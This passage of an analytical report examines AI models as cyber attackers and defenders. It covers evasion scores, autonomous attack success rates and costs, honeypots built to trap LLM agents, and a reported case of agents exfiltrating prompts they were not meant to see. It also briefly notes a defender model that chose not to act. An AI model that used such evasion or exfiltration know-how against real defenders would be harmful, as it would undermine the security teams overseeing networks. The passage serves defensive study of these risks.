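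Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect improvements in AI to help both sides equally, because attackers and defenders use the same models. Their experiments can't confirm this, since they tested only one attacking model against active defenders. Several of the researchers also work for companies that sell security products or simulated networks, so independent tests would be useful.

In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) let AI defenders propose actions but carried out only those that followed a strict format and appeared on an approved list. The defenders stopped an attack in 13 of 18 trials. In four of the five failures, the model's report did not follow the format, and in the fifth, the model decided not to act. Restrictions that keep a defender from doing damage can therefore also slow or prevent its response.

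Some evidence suggests that models are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. This fits Maloo's view that general progress does not automatically help a model anticipate an opponent. But it is a single comparison, and the evasion tasks may have been harder.

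Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the Zero Energy results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). According to Diario TI, he expects such attacks to be detectable but warns that detection only helps if defenders react in time.

Defenders have also begun to exploit the habits of AI attackers. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes honeypots, decoy systems that lure autonomous attackers into an isolated environment. For example, if an AI attacker tries every password it finds in a file, a defender can plant a false one that leads to the decoy and raises an alarm. An attacker that learns to distrust such passwords may ignore real ones.

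None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure whether an advantage erodes as opponents adapt. Researchers would have to run the same two sides against each other many times, let both keep notes, and track whether either side's advantage shrank. They could then repeat the series with new versions of the models to see whether an upgrade restores a lost advantage or only keeps pace with the opponent's upgrade.

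### Relearning faster than opponents respond

A system can try to escape the third premise by replacing its methods more quickly. New versions of models arrive quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend. But new versions also help opponents, and a method that opponents can defeat in a week will fail long before the next version arrives. Until then, the system has to adapt through its context and memory.

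If AI speeds up both sides equally, each side has the advantage for the same share of the time as before. Suppose attackers need 10 days to find a method and defenders then need 30 days to stop it. The method works for 30 days out of every 40, or 75% of the time. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, the method works for three days out of every four, which is still 75%. But both sides now go through ten times as many cycles, so they pay any fixed cost of testing an update ten times as often.

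The slowest step that AI can't speed up matters more. Suppose testing and installing an update takes two of the defenders' 30 days, and AI can't shorten that step. If AI cuts the other 28 days to 2.8, the defenders need 4.8 days in total, and the attackers' method works 83% of the time. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC advises installing security updates within hours instead of days, which addresses this kind of delay.

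### Play that opponents cannot exploit

A balanced strategy, like the seller's random requests for proof, still works when opponents study it. It lasts longer than the other ways of dealing with opponents who adapt, but it covers only choices whose payoffs the system knows. Buyers who cannot profit from bluffing about a cheaper offer may try something else, such as disputing the invoice. Attackers and traders can also switch to new moves.

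A balanced strategy also earns less against weak opponents. A seller that asks honest buyers for proof will annoy some of them, and one that treats every message as a possible trick will be slow and unpleasant to deal with. A company may therefore prefer a more trusting model that earns more from most customers, and accept that a few people will exploit it.

### Information that opponents lack

Private data, instructions and memory make a language model harder to predict, even if anyone can use the same model. If a model has none of these, an opponent can rent a copy and practise against it thousands of times before the real encounter, as researchers practised against KataGo. A copy that lacks the owner's private data may react differently from the owner's model, so the opponent has to learn from real encounters.

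Using secret information gradually reveals it. Each attack that exploits a secret software flaw, for example, reveals more about the flaw. AI agents may also disclose information directly. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report cases of prompt exfiltration, in which an agent obtains instructions it was not meant to see. They ran the attacker and defender on separate machines to prevent this.

Sole access to a better model is another private advantage, but rivals may soon catch up. AISI found that the leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months, according to AISI's list of its publications. AISI warns against using this result to predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. Haigh nevertheless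 expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

When two rivals use the same model, the one that can pay for more computation may stay ahead for a while. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress on simulated attacks up to the limit of 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. But a successful run on Zero Energy cost a median of $168, and many attackers could afford the same attack.

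### Success before opponents respond

Some advantages need to work only once. An attacker who steals a company's research still has it after the company repairs its network, so a short-lived advantage is enough if the model finishes before the defenders act. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI's researchers, whom Mathur quotes, write that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" an active security team.

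Suppose that in each hour of an attack, the defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping it. An attack that takes 15 hours then succeeds 46% of the time, and one that takes five hours succeeds 77% of the time. If the defenders use AI to raise their hourly chance to 20%, the success rates fall to 4% and 33%. Attackers can therefore benefit from working faster even if they never learn to avoid detection, and defenders can benefit from detecting attacks sooner.

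Acting before opponents can respond is much less useful to a trading fund, which has to keep making money after rivals have seen its earlier trades, or to a defender, who has to stop each new attack for as long as the network exists. A model that can complete a single attack before anyone responds may therefore still be unable to protect a network or run a fund against opponents who learn from every encounter.
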